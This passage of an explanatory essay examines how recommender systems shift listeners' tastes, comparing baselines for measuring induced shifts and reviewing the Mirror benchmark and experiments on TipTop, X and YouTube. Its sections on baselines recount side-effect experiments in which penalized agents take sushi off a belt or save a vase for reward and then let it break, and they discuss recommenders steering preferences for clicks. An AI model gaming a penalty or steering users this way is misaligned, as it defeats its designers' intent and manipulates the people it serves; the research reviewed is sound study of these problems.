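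### How bundles can preserve or amplify mistakes

A provider that knows both the listener's true tastes and their estimates can keep them overrating singing by continuing to pair it with jazz in proportions that produce no surprise. It can also make the error worse. In the table's last row, the extra jazz makes the record better than expected, but the listener cannot tell which attribute is responsible and raises their estimates of both. Their estimate for singing rises from 1 to 1.17, when the true value is 0. Della Lena and colleagues prove that this happens when the bundle favours the underrated attribute and either past errors in the two estimates go together or neither attribute dominates the bundle.

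Bundling can also help people discover products. To illustrate this, Della Lena and colleagues suggest, without data, that many people bought Microsoft Office for Word and learned the value of Excel because it came in the same package. In their model, a monopolist who cares mostly about later profits sustains demand for an overrated good if its perceived margin is higher than the true margin of the best good. Otherwise, the monopolist helps the consumer discover the best good.

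It is hard to know someone's true tastes better than they do, but a provider can slow their learning without that knowledge. Suppose a listener has heard nine jazz records with singing, one instrumental jazz record and one song without jazz. From the nine mixed records, they have become fairly sure of the total value of jazz and singing, but have learned nothing about how the two compare. Their estimate of the difference in value has variance 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in a single experience. Ten more mixed records would not change this variance, while one more instrumental record would cut it by about a third.

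Popularity-biased exposure therefore slows learning in the model. A service that favours what people already consume most keeps supplying the familiar combination, so each new experience mostly repeats what they have already learned. Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider that does not know the consumer's tastes can slow learning most effectively by offering, among bundles of equal size, the one most closely aligned with the dominant pattern of past consumption. Learning is fastest when people meet each good alone and equally often.

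The model suits the attributes of a single item better than the tracks in a playlist, since a listener who hears ten tracks one after another can judge each of them. It also assumes that people remember and weigh all their experiences correctly.

In *Familiarizing with Music*, Moscati, Afchar and colleagues (2025) used Deezer logs to study how people enter a genre. They treated six months of each user's plays as what the user already knew, then followed the user's first tracks from clusters of music that were new to them. Users began with tracks that were more popular and less typical of the genre, then moved on to less popular and more typical ones. If the early tracks blend jazz with familiar pop, a newcomer may need to hear many of them to find out whether they like the jazz. The same sequence would also fit an acquired taste, such as reviewers coming to like strong ale, so it does not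 establish that users had the taste from the start.

### Whether there is a taste to discover

The best-known version of the idea that tastes are fixed but unknown is the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Plott argues that people have coherent preferences that their first choices may not reflect. People show biases in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough practice and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect what they prefer.

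The process may stop early, because trying new things takes time, effort or money. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) studied this limit in an online experiment that gave participants a utility function. The experimenters therefore knew the "true" tastes and could easily identify mistakes, but such an experiment cannot show that people have fixed tastes outside it. A later theoretical paper, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), concludes that choices eventually settle, though not necessarily on what people truly prefer. People reverse their choices while learning, and they grow more pessimistic about things they have not tried. A likely reason is that people try things they overrate and correct the error, but leave things they underrate untried. Years of steady pop listening are therefore weak evidence that someone would not have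 liked jazz.

The rival view is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Kanwal and Tran cite 1995 work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, in which people's stated preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or price them. They also cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If someone had no settled taste before being asked, their later answer may be neither right nor wrong, which affects whether a change in preference can be illegitimate.

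Inconsistent answers alone can't show whether people discover their tastes or construct them. Della Lena and colleagues point out that their consumer also gives inconsistent valuations, even though the true taste is fixed, because the estimated value of a good depends on what came with it. The effects of experience separate the two views more clearly. If people discover their tastes, wording and presentation should influence them less with practice, and people with the same taste should reach the same preferences even after different experiences, whereas if they construct their tastes, those different experiences can have a lasting effect on what they prefer.

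In experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, displaying a false predicted rating shifted people's valuations of a song even when they had just heard it, which counts against a simple version of discovery. But Plott's hypothesis requires repeated practice with something at stake, and hearing a song once provides little practice. A service could run a better test by introducing similar newcomers to jazz through different, randomly chosen records, then giving them all the same long and varied selection. Lasting differences between the groups would favour construction over discovery.

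### Patterns to look for over time

The explanations predict different outcomes if the service keeps playing jazz to the listener, and if it then switches to other music.

| Cause | While jazz keeps playing | After a switch to other music |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Liking rises by smaller and smaller steps. | Liking for jazz falls as the new music pulls taste its way. |
| Boredom | Interest in a repeated track falls after an early peak. | Interest may recover after a rest. |
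| Conditioning | Liking rises while jazz beats expectations, then may swing back. | Liking for jazz depends on whether the new music pleases or disappoints. |
| Hedonic adaptation | Liking drifts back to its old level. | The drift continues unchanged. |
| Growing expertise | Taste moves towards what experienced listeners like, at a personal pace. | The listener keeps the level they have reached. |
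| Ageing | Taste changes over years. | The change continues. |
| Discovery | Choices may reverse early on, then settle. | The listener still knows that they like jazz. |
| Construction | Answers vary with the question and the setting. | The result depends on the new setting. |

An analyst can rarely tell familiarity from discovery by the rise alone. With γ at 0.3, mere exposure closes 83% of the distance to jazz after five tracks. The listener who began with one instrumental record and an estimate of 1 also loses 83% of their error after five more. An analyst who can choose γ freely could therefore fit either explanation to the same few months of clicks.

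Switching the listener to other music separates mere exposure from discovery much better. After five tracks that have nothing in common with jazz, only 17% of the acquired liking would remain under the mere exposure rule, while the discoverer's estimate would not change. To run this test, the service would have to withhold jazz for a while and then offer the listener the same slate as before. It would also need to know what the listener played elsewhere, since someone who has discovered jazz is likely to seek it out, and those plays would keep it familiar.

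## Choosing the baseline against which a shift is measured

The jazz listener's gap between jazz and pop closed from −0.75 to 0, but some of that change might have happened whatever the service did. How much of it the service caused depends on the baseline, which is how the listener's preferences would have changed under some alternative. Two people can agree on every measurement of the listener's taste and still disagree about the service's influence because they use different baselines.

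### One listener and three verdicts

Let $u_t^{\pi}$ be the listener's preferences at time *t* under the service's policy π, and $u_t^{b}$ their preferences at the same time under the baseline *b*. Both courses start from the same preferences, $u_0$. The total shift then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{u_t^{\pi}-u_0}_{\text{total shift}} \;=\; \underbrace{u_t^{b}-u_0}_{\text{natural shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{u_t^{\pi}-u_t^{b}}_{\text{induced shift}}$$

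The total does not depend on *b*, but both of its parts do. Suppose we could rerun the listener's three months with other feeds. With tracks picked at random, the gap ends at −0.35. A chronological feed lists new tracks from the artists and friends the listener follows, newest first. With that feed the gap ends at −0.10, because one of those friends has taken up jazz.

| Baseline | Gap after three months under the baseline | Natural shift | Induced shift |
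|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random feed | −0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Chronological feed | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

The share of the change attributed to the service is 100%, 47% or 13%, depending on which row's baseline is used. An accuser would prefer the first row and the company would prefer the last, so a judge should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

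The induced shift can also be in the opposite direction to the visible one, or occur when there is no visible shift. If a random feed would have taken the gap to +0.20, the service held the listener back from jazz, even though they moved towards it. If the service had kept the gap at −0.75 while a random feed would have narrowed it to −0.35, the induced shift would be −0.40, although the listener's taste never changed.

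Six baselines are worth considering, each for a different question. A "yes" in the last column means that a company can observe the baseline, though only in a group of similar users, because no one can go through the same three months twice.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | How far has this person moved? | Roughly, from early choices or a survey |
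| No system | What difference does having the service make? | Partly, if some users agree to go without it |
| Random recommender | What difference does the service's selection make? | Yes |
| Chronological feed | What would change if the service stopped ranking? | Yes, on services where people follow others |
| Previous algorithm | What did the latest update change? | Yes |
| Idealized user who can see all content | How would this person's taste have developed with full knowledge of what exists? | No |

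### Initial preferences

Comparing people with their former selves is the simplest method, because it requires no guess about what would have happened without the recommender. It correctly excludes the tastes people already had, but it attributes every later change to the recommender, including changes caused by age, new friends or film soundtracks. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static. The result also depends on the starting date. If someone has used a service for ten years but the log covers only the last two, the service may already have partly shaped their "initial" preferences.

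Researchers studying AI side effects have run into the same problem. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested ways to stop an agent from needlessly disrupting its surroundings. In one simulation, the agent has to reach a goal while a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach the goal just as fast without touching the sushi. But when the researchers penalized departures from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because someone eating it would have been an irreversible change. Similarly, penalizing a recommender for any departure from users' initial preferences would give it an incentive to stop their tastes from maturing.

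### Clicks and favourites in the Mirror benchmark

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu et al., 2022) presents Mirror, a benchmark that tests ranking algorithms on simulated users and uses their initial preferences as the baseline. Mirror first shows each item to a user on its own and records the probability of a click. It treats these probabilities as the user's initial preferences, and the items with the highest probabilities as the user's favourites.

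Two numbers then describe any list of items. The click rate, *C*, is the average chance of a click per item. The favourite share, *F*, is the fraction of expected clicks that go to favourites. The Manipulation Score compares a list *D* with an "unbiased" ranking *U* of the same items:

$$\text{score} = \exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U-F_D}{F_U+F_D},\,0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{C_D-C_U}{C_D+C_U},\,0\right\}\right)$$

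A list scores 1, meaning no manipulation, if it neither lowers the favourite share nor raises the click rate. The highest possible score is *e*², about 7.4.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller choosing between three forms of transport. The favourite is fast but expensive (time 0.1, price 0.8), and its rival is slow but cheap (time 0.8, price 0.2). The third option (time 1.0, price 0.4) is worse than the rival in both respects, so it acts as a decoy that makes the rival look good. The simulated traveller always looks at the first item on the list, but looks at the second only 80% of the time and the third only 60% of the time.

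| Order of the list | Click rate | Favourite share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite first | 0.2559 | 0.4992 |
| Rival and decoy first | 0.2642 | 0.2415 |

If the favourite-first order is the reference, the score is about 1.44. Nearly all of this comes from the fall in favourite share, which contributes 0.348 to the exponent, while the 3% rise in clicks contributes only 0.016. By the paper's formula, the traveller would click on the favourite 52.5% of the time and the rival 50% of the time if each appeared alone, so the favourite share can halve even though the traveller hardly cares which of the two they get.

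The traveller's taste does not change in this example either, since they value time and money the same way throughout. Zhu and colleagues assume that clicks reflect a user's true preferences at that moment, so for them a reordered list can change preferences. In the narrower sense of preference, reordering the list changes only the feed.

The formal definition of an unbiased ranking causes a further problem. A ranking qualifies if the chance of a click never rises from one place on the list to the next. Both the order with the favourite first (0.38, 0.24, 0.14) and the order with the rival and decoy first (0.39, 0.21, 0.19) meet this condition. The formula then takes the lowest favourite share and the highest click rate among all qualifying orders, so the decoy order scores 1 and the manipulation does not show. A December 2023 revision of *Understanding or Manipulation* keeps this definition.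 However, both versions also describe the unbiased policy as one that ranks items by the user's initial preferences, which puts the favourite first and gives a score of 1.44. Anyone who uses the benchmark should adopt that description as the definition.

### Why Mirror counts discovery as manipulation

In the revised text of *Understanding or Manipulation*, manipulation requires that the user's preferences change during the interaction and that the change bring the platform more revenue, for example through clicks. Zhu and colleagues deliberately leave out the platform's intentions because, they argue, the harm is the same whether or not the platform intends it. Their conditions also leave out how the change came about.

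Suppose the jazz listener starts by clicking on 20% of tracks, and 80% of those clicks go to their initial favourites, which are all pop. After finding out that they enjoy jazz, they click on 30% of tracks, and only 40% of those clicks go to the old favourites. The formula gives a score of 1.70, which is worse than the decoy's. Zhu and colleagues calculate the score only for single lists, but they also report the click rate and favourite share over many rounds of recommendation, and discovery moves both in the direction they treat as manipulative.

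In one of their simulations, the users could arguably have been better off. The items belonged to ten topics of differing quality, and better items used less of a user's limited time. A policy that planned ahead steered people towards topics that would keep them on the platform for longer. For the first nine rounds it got fewer clicks than a policy that followed initial tastes, and from the tenth round it got more. Its overall click rate was 38.6%, compared with 36.3% for the other policy, and the favourite share was 28%, compared with 67%. The benchmark cannot distinguish a policy that wears down a user's taste from one that introduces the user to something better.

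Another of the experiments shows that initial preferences are not a sufficient baseline even for the benchmark's own purposes. Zhu and colleagues simulated users from an online game company's records and compared each user's ranked list of favourites before and after, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (nothing in common). A policy trained to maximize clicks produced a shift of 0.774, but a policy that always ranked items by initial preferences still produced one of 0.650. The click-maximizing policy therefore shifted tastes by only 0.124 more than a policy designed to serve the original ones. One of the paper's graphs subtracts the second policy's shift in this way, which amounts to using that policy as the baseline.

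### No system at all

The most intuitive alternative is a world in which the recommender does nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this precise for AI systems in general. They describe a person at each moment by a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over time the person passes through a sequence of states, $\xi^{\theta} = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over these sequences when the system follows an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

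$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^{\theta} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The definition compares probabilities because chance also affects tastes. The listener might meet a jazz-loving friend with or without the service, and the meeting counts as the service's influence only if the service made it more likely. Any difference in the distribution counts as influence, however small or welcome, so an analyst needs a separate measure of size.

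A baseline of not using the service correctly subtracts the effects of growing older, making friends and everything else that happens outside the service. But the remainder includes the effect of having millions of tracks at hand, which would influence people's tastes even if the service recommended nothing. It is also unclear what the listener would do instead. They might turn to a radio station, or to a rival service with a very similar recommender, in which case the comparison would be between two recommenders. A company could ask randomly chosen users to stay away for three months, but it would get no clicks from them during that time, so it would have to test their taste afterwards on the same tracks as everyone else's.

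Inaction is easy to define for the agent in the sushi world, which can stand still. A recommender has to put something on the screen, and even a blank page would affect what people do next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume that an inaction policy exists, but acknowledge that it is hard to specify in practice. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where specifying one is especially hard.

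The natural course may also be a bad one. Someone may be drifting towards conspiracy theories without any help from a recommender, and a system that drew them back would count as inducing a shift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that keeping people on their natural course rules out helping them do better, which is the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

Krakovna and colleagues found an odder problem when they penalized departures from the inaction baseline. In another of their simulated worlds, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing. A recommender under such a penalty could introduce the listener to jazz, collect the extra clicks and then steer them back to pop, because they would never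 have found jazz without the service.

### A random recommender in place of an all-knowing user

To define "natural" preference change, Carroll and colleagues (2022) first imagined an "omniscient" user who has direct access to all content, can process it and fully controls how their own preferences develop. The gap between this user's preferences and a real user's would show what the real user had lost or gained by seeing only a small, selected part of the catalogue. No omniscient user exists to provide data, so they substituted a recommender that fills its slates at random, and they call the changes that occur under it natural preference shifts.

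They reason that a recommender influences what people believe is available as well as what they see. A listener whose slates are 60% jazz may come to think that most of the service's music is jazz. This belief matters a great deal in the simulation, because users there tend to adopt preferences that they expect future slates to satisfy, though they weigh this against what they would enjoy under their current preferences. The policy does not choose random slates, and on average their mix matches the catalogue's. Users who see enough of them will form an accurate idea of what the catalogue contains, which is part of what the omniscient user knows.

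The approximation is much weaker for finding particular things. Suppose the listener would love a kind of bebop that makes up one track in a thousand. After 50 random slates of ten tracks each, there is still a 61% chance that they have seen none of it, whereas an omniscient user would know about it from the start. A random feed can therefore miss discoveries that a well-informed person would have made. Some of the listener's induced shift of 0.35 may be such a discovery, which the service merely brought about sooner.

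Random feeds also have effects of their own. Under the mere exposure rule, a random feed would pull everyone's taste towards the mix of the catalogue. A listener's "natural" taste would then depend on whether the service stocked 5% jazz or 30%, and on whether it drew all tracks with equal chances or drew popular ones more often. An analyst who reports a random baseline should state what the feed drew from and with what weights. Experiments that give real users random feeds also have to allow for people who lose patience and leave.

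In the simulation, users' preferences changed under the random recommender. These preferences were points on a circle and began close together. The random feed left them fairly spread out, but they drifted towards the region opposite the one where both the reinforcement learning policy and the myopic policy pushed them. To measure the distance between two preference trajectories, Carroll and colleagues took the items that users chose under a policy and calculated how much the same users would have valued them with the baseline's preferences. The first three columns of figures give the total value of the chosen items, and the last two give the distances, found by subtraction.

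| Policy | Value to users as they became | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from random feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |

The choice of baseline hardly matters for the myopic policy. For the reinforcement learning policy, the random baseline gives a larger distance than initial preferences do, because the simulated users would otherwise have drifted away from where the policy took them. In the jazz listener's case, the random baseline gave a smaller induced shift, because the listener was already heading towards jazz. Subtracting natural change can therefore make a recommender look either more or less influential.

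Carroll and colleagues treat the random course as one example of "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be particularly harmful, and not as the best course for users. They treat a large departure from it as a reason to investigate. They expect their list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so a recommender can cause shifts outside the list and still be harmless.

### Chronological feeds and earlier algorithms

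A chronological feed is a more practical baseline than a random one because people might actually use it, and it keeps the influence of the friends and artists they have chosen to follow. Subtracting the shift measured under a chronological feed leaves the effect of the service's ranking and of anything the service adds from outside the user's network.

But the service may have influenced whom people follow. If it suggested the friend who took up jazz, then part of the listener's natural shift of 0.65 came from the service, and the induced shift of 0.10 is too low. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often, even if nobody intended that. If one jazz label releases a track every day and the listener's favourite pop singer releases one a year, the feed will be full of jazz.

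The previous algorithm is often the easiest baseline for a company to observe, because the company can leave some users on the old version when it tests an update. The comparison correctly removes the effects of everything the two versions share, such as the catalogue, the page layout and the time of year, but it also removes any shared influence on taste. If the old algorithm would have taken the listener's gap to −0.05, the update has an induced shift of only 0.05. Ten updates that each added 0.05 would move the listener by 0.5 in total, but each test would measure a shift of only 0.05.

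A new algorithm that learns from the old one's records is likely to influence users in similar ways. Zhu and colleagues trained several ranking algorithms on mixtures of data from two policies, one that followed users' initial preferences and one that maximized clicks. The larger the share of data from the click-maximizing policy, the more the new algorithms generally behaved like it. Comparing such an algorithm with its predecessor would miss any influence the two share.

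Rystrøm's study of Amazon book ratings has a similar limit, since it compares Amazon with its own past. Even if changing preferences did become harder after 1998, the study cannot show how much harder Amazon had already made it by then than it would have been without a recommender.

Krakovna and colleagues studied a baseline that also resets as the system acts. Their stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The agent then has no reason to take the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. It also has no reason to put the vase back, because it is penalized only once for saving it.

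A simple version of this comparison misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, the comparison takes the vase's position on the belt as given, so the vase breaks in the baseline too. A service that compared its recommender with a random feed one week at a time could make the same mistake. Suppose the recommender persuades the listener to follow a jazz label in the first week. The listener's taste is the same at the end of that week, and in later weeks the label's new releases reach them whichever feed the service uses, so the comparison would miss any change in taste those releases cause.

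Krakovna and colleagues solve this by projecting both situations forward, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and comparing the two futures. A music service could do something similar by giving two groups of users different feeds for a week, then giving both the same feed and continuing to measure their tastes for several months.

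## Measuring induced shifts in experiments with real users

A company can estimate an average induced shift by giving different feeds to large random groups, with one feed as the baseline, and comparing the groups' tastes afterwards. Researchers have run several such experiments, but most measured what people watched or their political opinions, so the results need careful interpretation as evidence about taste.

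### Two million users on a random feed

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used the random baseline on TipTop, a pseudonym for a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million monthly users. People use it largely to find posts to forward on WhatsApp. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform turned off personalization in the feeds of two million randomly chosen users. Another six million, also chosen at random, kept the usual algorithm.

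TipTop's algorithm gives each user a list of preference weights and ranks posts by how well they match it. For the treated users, the platform replaced this list every day with random numbers centred on the average user's weights. The posts these users saw had 58% fewer views on average than those in the control group's feeds, so they were less popular as well as less personalised.

Kalra was mainly interested in toxic posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority, and used a Google classifier to find them. The classifier was rough, with an F1 score of only 0.39. This score accounts for both missed posts and false alarms, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The results cover the first month and 231,814 active users of the app in Hindi.

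| Average per user in the first month | Usual algorithm | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 0.040 | 0.047 | +18% |

*Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) attributes the 27% fall mainly to lower platform use among people with a strong interest in toxic posts. The averages in the table suggest a more even split, since people viewed 14% fewer posts and the toxic fraction of what they viewed also fell by about 14%.

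The random feed moved users' exposure to toxic posts towards the average. The fifth of users who had previously seen the highest proportion of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, while the fifth who had seen the lowest proportion saw 35% more.

After the experiment ended, interviewers surveyed about 8,400 of the users. The treated and control groups gave similar answers about a wealth tax and redistribution, and the survey was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more.

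### Why the results suggest stable tastes

Kalra found that users who saw fewer toxic posts shared a larger fraction of those they did see. If seeing toxic posts gave people a taste for them, these users should have gradually lost interest and shared a smaller fraction. Users who began with the least toxic feeds saw 35% more toxic posts but shared only 3% more, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

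Seeing fewer toxic posts can produce the higher sharing rate even if the user's taste stays fixed. Suppose a user shares one post out of every ten and assigns toxic posts a utility 1 higher than the others. Under the conditional logit rule, each toxic post has a 16% chance of being shared if four of the ten are toxic, and a 20% chance if only two are.

But a comparison with other posts complicates this reading. Dividing the group averages in the table gives a sharing rate for toxic posts of 2.5% in the control group and 2.8% in the treated group. This rise is smaller than 18% because Kalra averaged each user's own rate. For all other posts, the rate fell from 7.9% to 5.9%. By the method used for the jazz listener, the gap in value between toxic and other posts narrowed from −1.14 to −0.76, as if people's taste for toxic posts had grown after the platform stopped selecting them.

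A likelier explanation is that the algorithm had been good at finding the greetings and religious posts each person wanted to forward, and the random feed was not. Under the random feed, the average harmless post therefore appealed less to the person who saw it, even if that person's taste stayed the same. To check this, the platform would have had to show both groups the same posts.

### What the random feed leaves open

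The chance of leaving the platform was 3.0% in the control group and 3.6% in the treated group. Treated users with a strong interest in toxic posts also reported spending more time on other video apps, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06). If they found toxic posts on those apps, their total exposure fell by less than their exposure on TipTop did.

Kalra calculated Lee bounds, which give the lowest and highest values an estimate could take depending on which users left. For the users who began with the most toxic feeds, the estimated rise in the sharing rate is 0.016, and the bounds run from −0.398 to 0.017. This range includes zero, so it does not establish that the rate rose, although Kalra describes the bounds as tight.

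Everyone in the analysis had also used the algorithm before the experiment, viewing at least 200 posts in December 2022. If it had already given some of them a taste for toxic posts, that taste could easily have lasted through a month of random ones. The experiment is better evidence that tastes did not change quickly in early 2023 than that the algorithm had never changed them.

The survey has a different limitation. It measures political attitudes, such as views on a wealth tax, and someone can start or stop enjoying abusive posts without changing their mind about taxes.

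Kalra also fitted a model of sharing, in which *s* is the toxic fraction of what a user shares, *q* is the toxic fraction of their feed and *p* is their taste for toxic posts:

$$s = q^{\theta}\,p^{1-\theta}$$

The estimate of θ is 0.16, so halving the toxic fraction of someone's feed would lower the toxic fraction of their shares by only about 10%. This is a useful estimate of how far sharing follows the feed, but it can't be evidence that tastes are fixed, because the model assumes that a user's taste, *p*, never changes. In the model, the feed influences people only by changing their idea of what others find acceptable. The model also assumes that the feed matched each user's taste before the experiment, so any taste the algorithm had already created would count as the user's own.

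### Adding and removing X's algorithm

TipTop only removed an algorithm, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of both turning one on and turning it off. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited American users, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

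The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
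| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. On an index of all the policy questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. The measured change from switching off was +0.02, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, whereas a symmetrical effect would have been −0.12. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other party.

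Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on began following conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. People who switch the algorithm off usually keep following these accounts, so the algorithm still affects their chronological feeds.

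Another possible explanation is that the two starting groups were different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more frequent users of X. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that it could come from unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. To rule that out, someone would have to assign new users to their first feed at random and later switch half of each group.

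The asymmetry matters for the jazz listener whichever explanation is right. Suppose the service closed the gap between jazz and pop from −0.75 to 0 for thousands of listeners, and a researcher then moves half of them to a random feed. If they all still like jazz as much as pop a month later, the two groups will have the same taste and the measured induced shift will be zero, although the service caused a shift of 0.75. Removing an algorithm tests whether its effect lasts without it. This is one reason to be cautious about the TipTop results and about an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which found no political effects from switching to a chronological feed.

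Some effects do shrink when exposure is reduced. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in people's feeds. More exposure made people feel about two points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and less exposure made them feel about two points warmer. This experiment also measured an attitude rather than a taste. The closest measure of taste in either X experiment is the record of whom people followed, and people may follow an account to keep an eye on it as well as because they enjoy it.

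### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube so they could control every slate. In three experiments with about 2,500 people each, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. People with clear views started with a video from their own side. After each video, the site offered four suggestions. For half the participants, two agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For the other half, three agreed and one disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions on the policy about a week before the session and immediately after it.

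The slanted slates raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. People who picked at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. Under the slanted system, a random picker has a 75% chance of staying on the first video's side at the first choice. The chance falls to 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three choices, because each slate leans towards the side of the video the person has just watched. The average across the four choices is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

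The change in the slates is therefore enough to explain the change in viewing. People in every group did prefer their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than a random picker would. But the experiment gives no sign that the slanted slates strengthened that preference.

The recommendations hardly changed policy attitudes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The only significant effects of the recommendations appeared in the third experiment, where slanted slates made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates whose first video was conservative more conservative by 0.05. The questions were sensitive enough to detect a change, because the choice of first video shifted moderates by two to three times the smallest detectable effect. In a fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos,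 and some watched a sequence of increasingly extreme ones. Liu and colleagues report no detectable polarizing effect from the recommendations across the four experiments overall, but they stress that they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or on small groups of vulnerable people.

### Bots that replay real viewing histories

Another way to get a baseline is to replace the user with a program. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 125 people, many of them heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The others chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such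 as always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for those who watched the most far-right ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, and that any influence the recommender has is moderating.

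The experiment does not fully support the first half of that conclusion. The researchers define a person's "preference" as how partisan their viewing was minus how partisan the rule-following bot's viewing was. This difference includes habits, moods, links from other websites and any taste that YouTube had given the person earlier. The real person also saw recommendations while building up the history, so the copying bot does not show what they would have watched without recommendations. The experiment measures consumption and recommendations, but it cannot detect an induced shift in taste because bots have no tastes.

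For the same reason, bots are very good for studying how the system learns. In a second experiment, which measured changes in YouTube's estimate of the viewer, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to centrist ones. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommended the same mix as it would to a centrist viewer. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. The homepage took longer to adjust for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos than for those that had watched 30, but the sidebar did not.

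The results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. The histories came from desktop computers, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender responded.

### Films people expect to like and genres they explore

Two experiments with films and music come closer to the jazz case. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) studied MovieLens users. For each user, they randomly varied which films the site recommended, and they asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than drawing attention to a film could explain. They also changed what users expected of the films and made them less uncertain. The experiment measured beliefs and consumption, not taste.

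In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration and listening preferences*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) had people explore a new genre of music in four sessions over six weeks. The first playlist was either close to the listener's current taste or more typical of the genre. It influenced how personalized a playlist people chose in the second session, but the influence faded after that. Over the six weeks, people's most-played tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre.

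Those tracks are still a record of consumption, but they are better evidence of taste than clicks inside the experimental tool because the listening happened outside it. However, people had chosen which genre to explore, so they may have been heading towards it anyway, like the jazz listener whose friend took up jazz.

### When one group's feed affects another's

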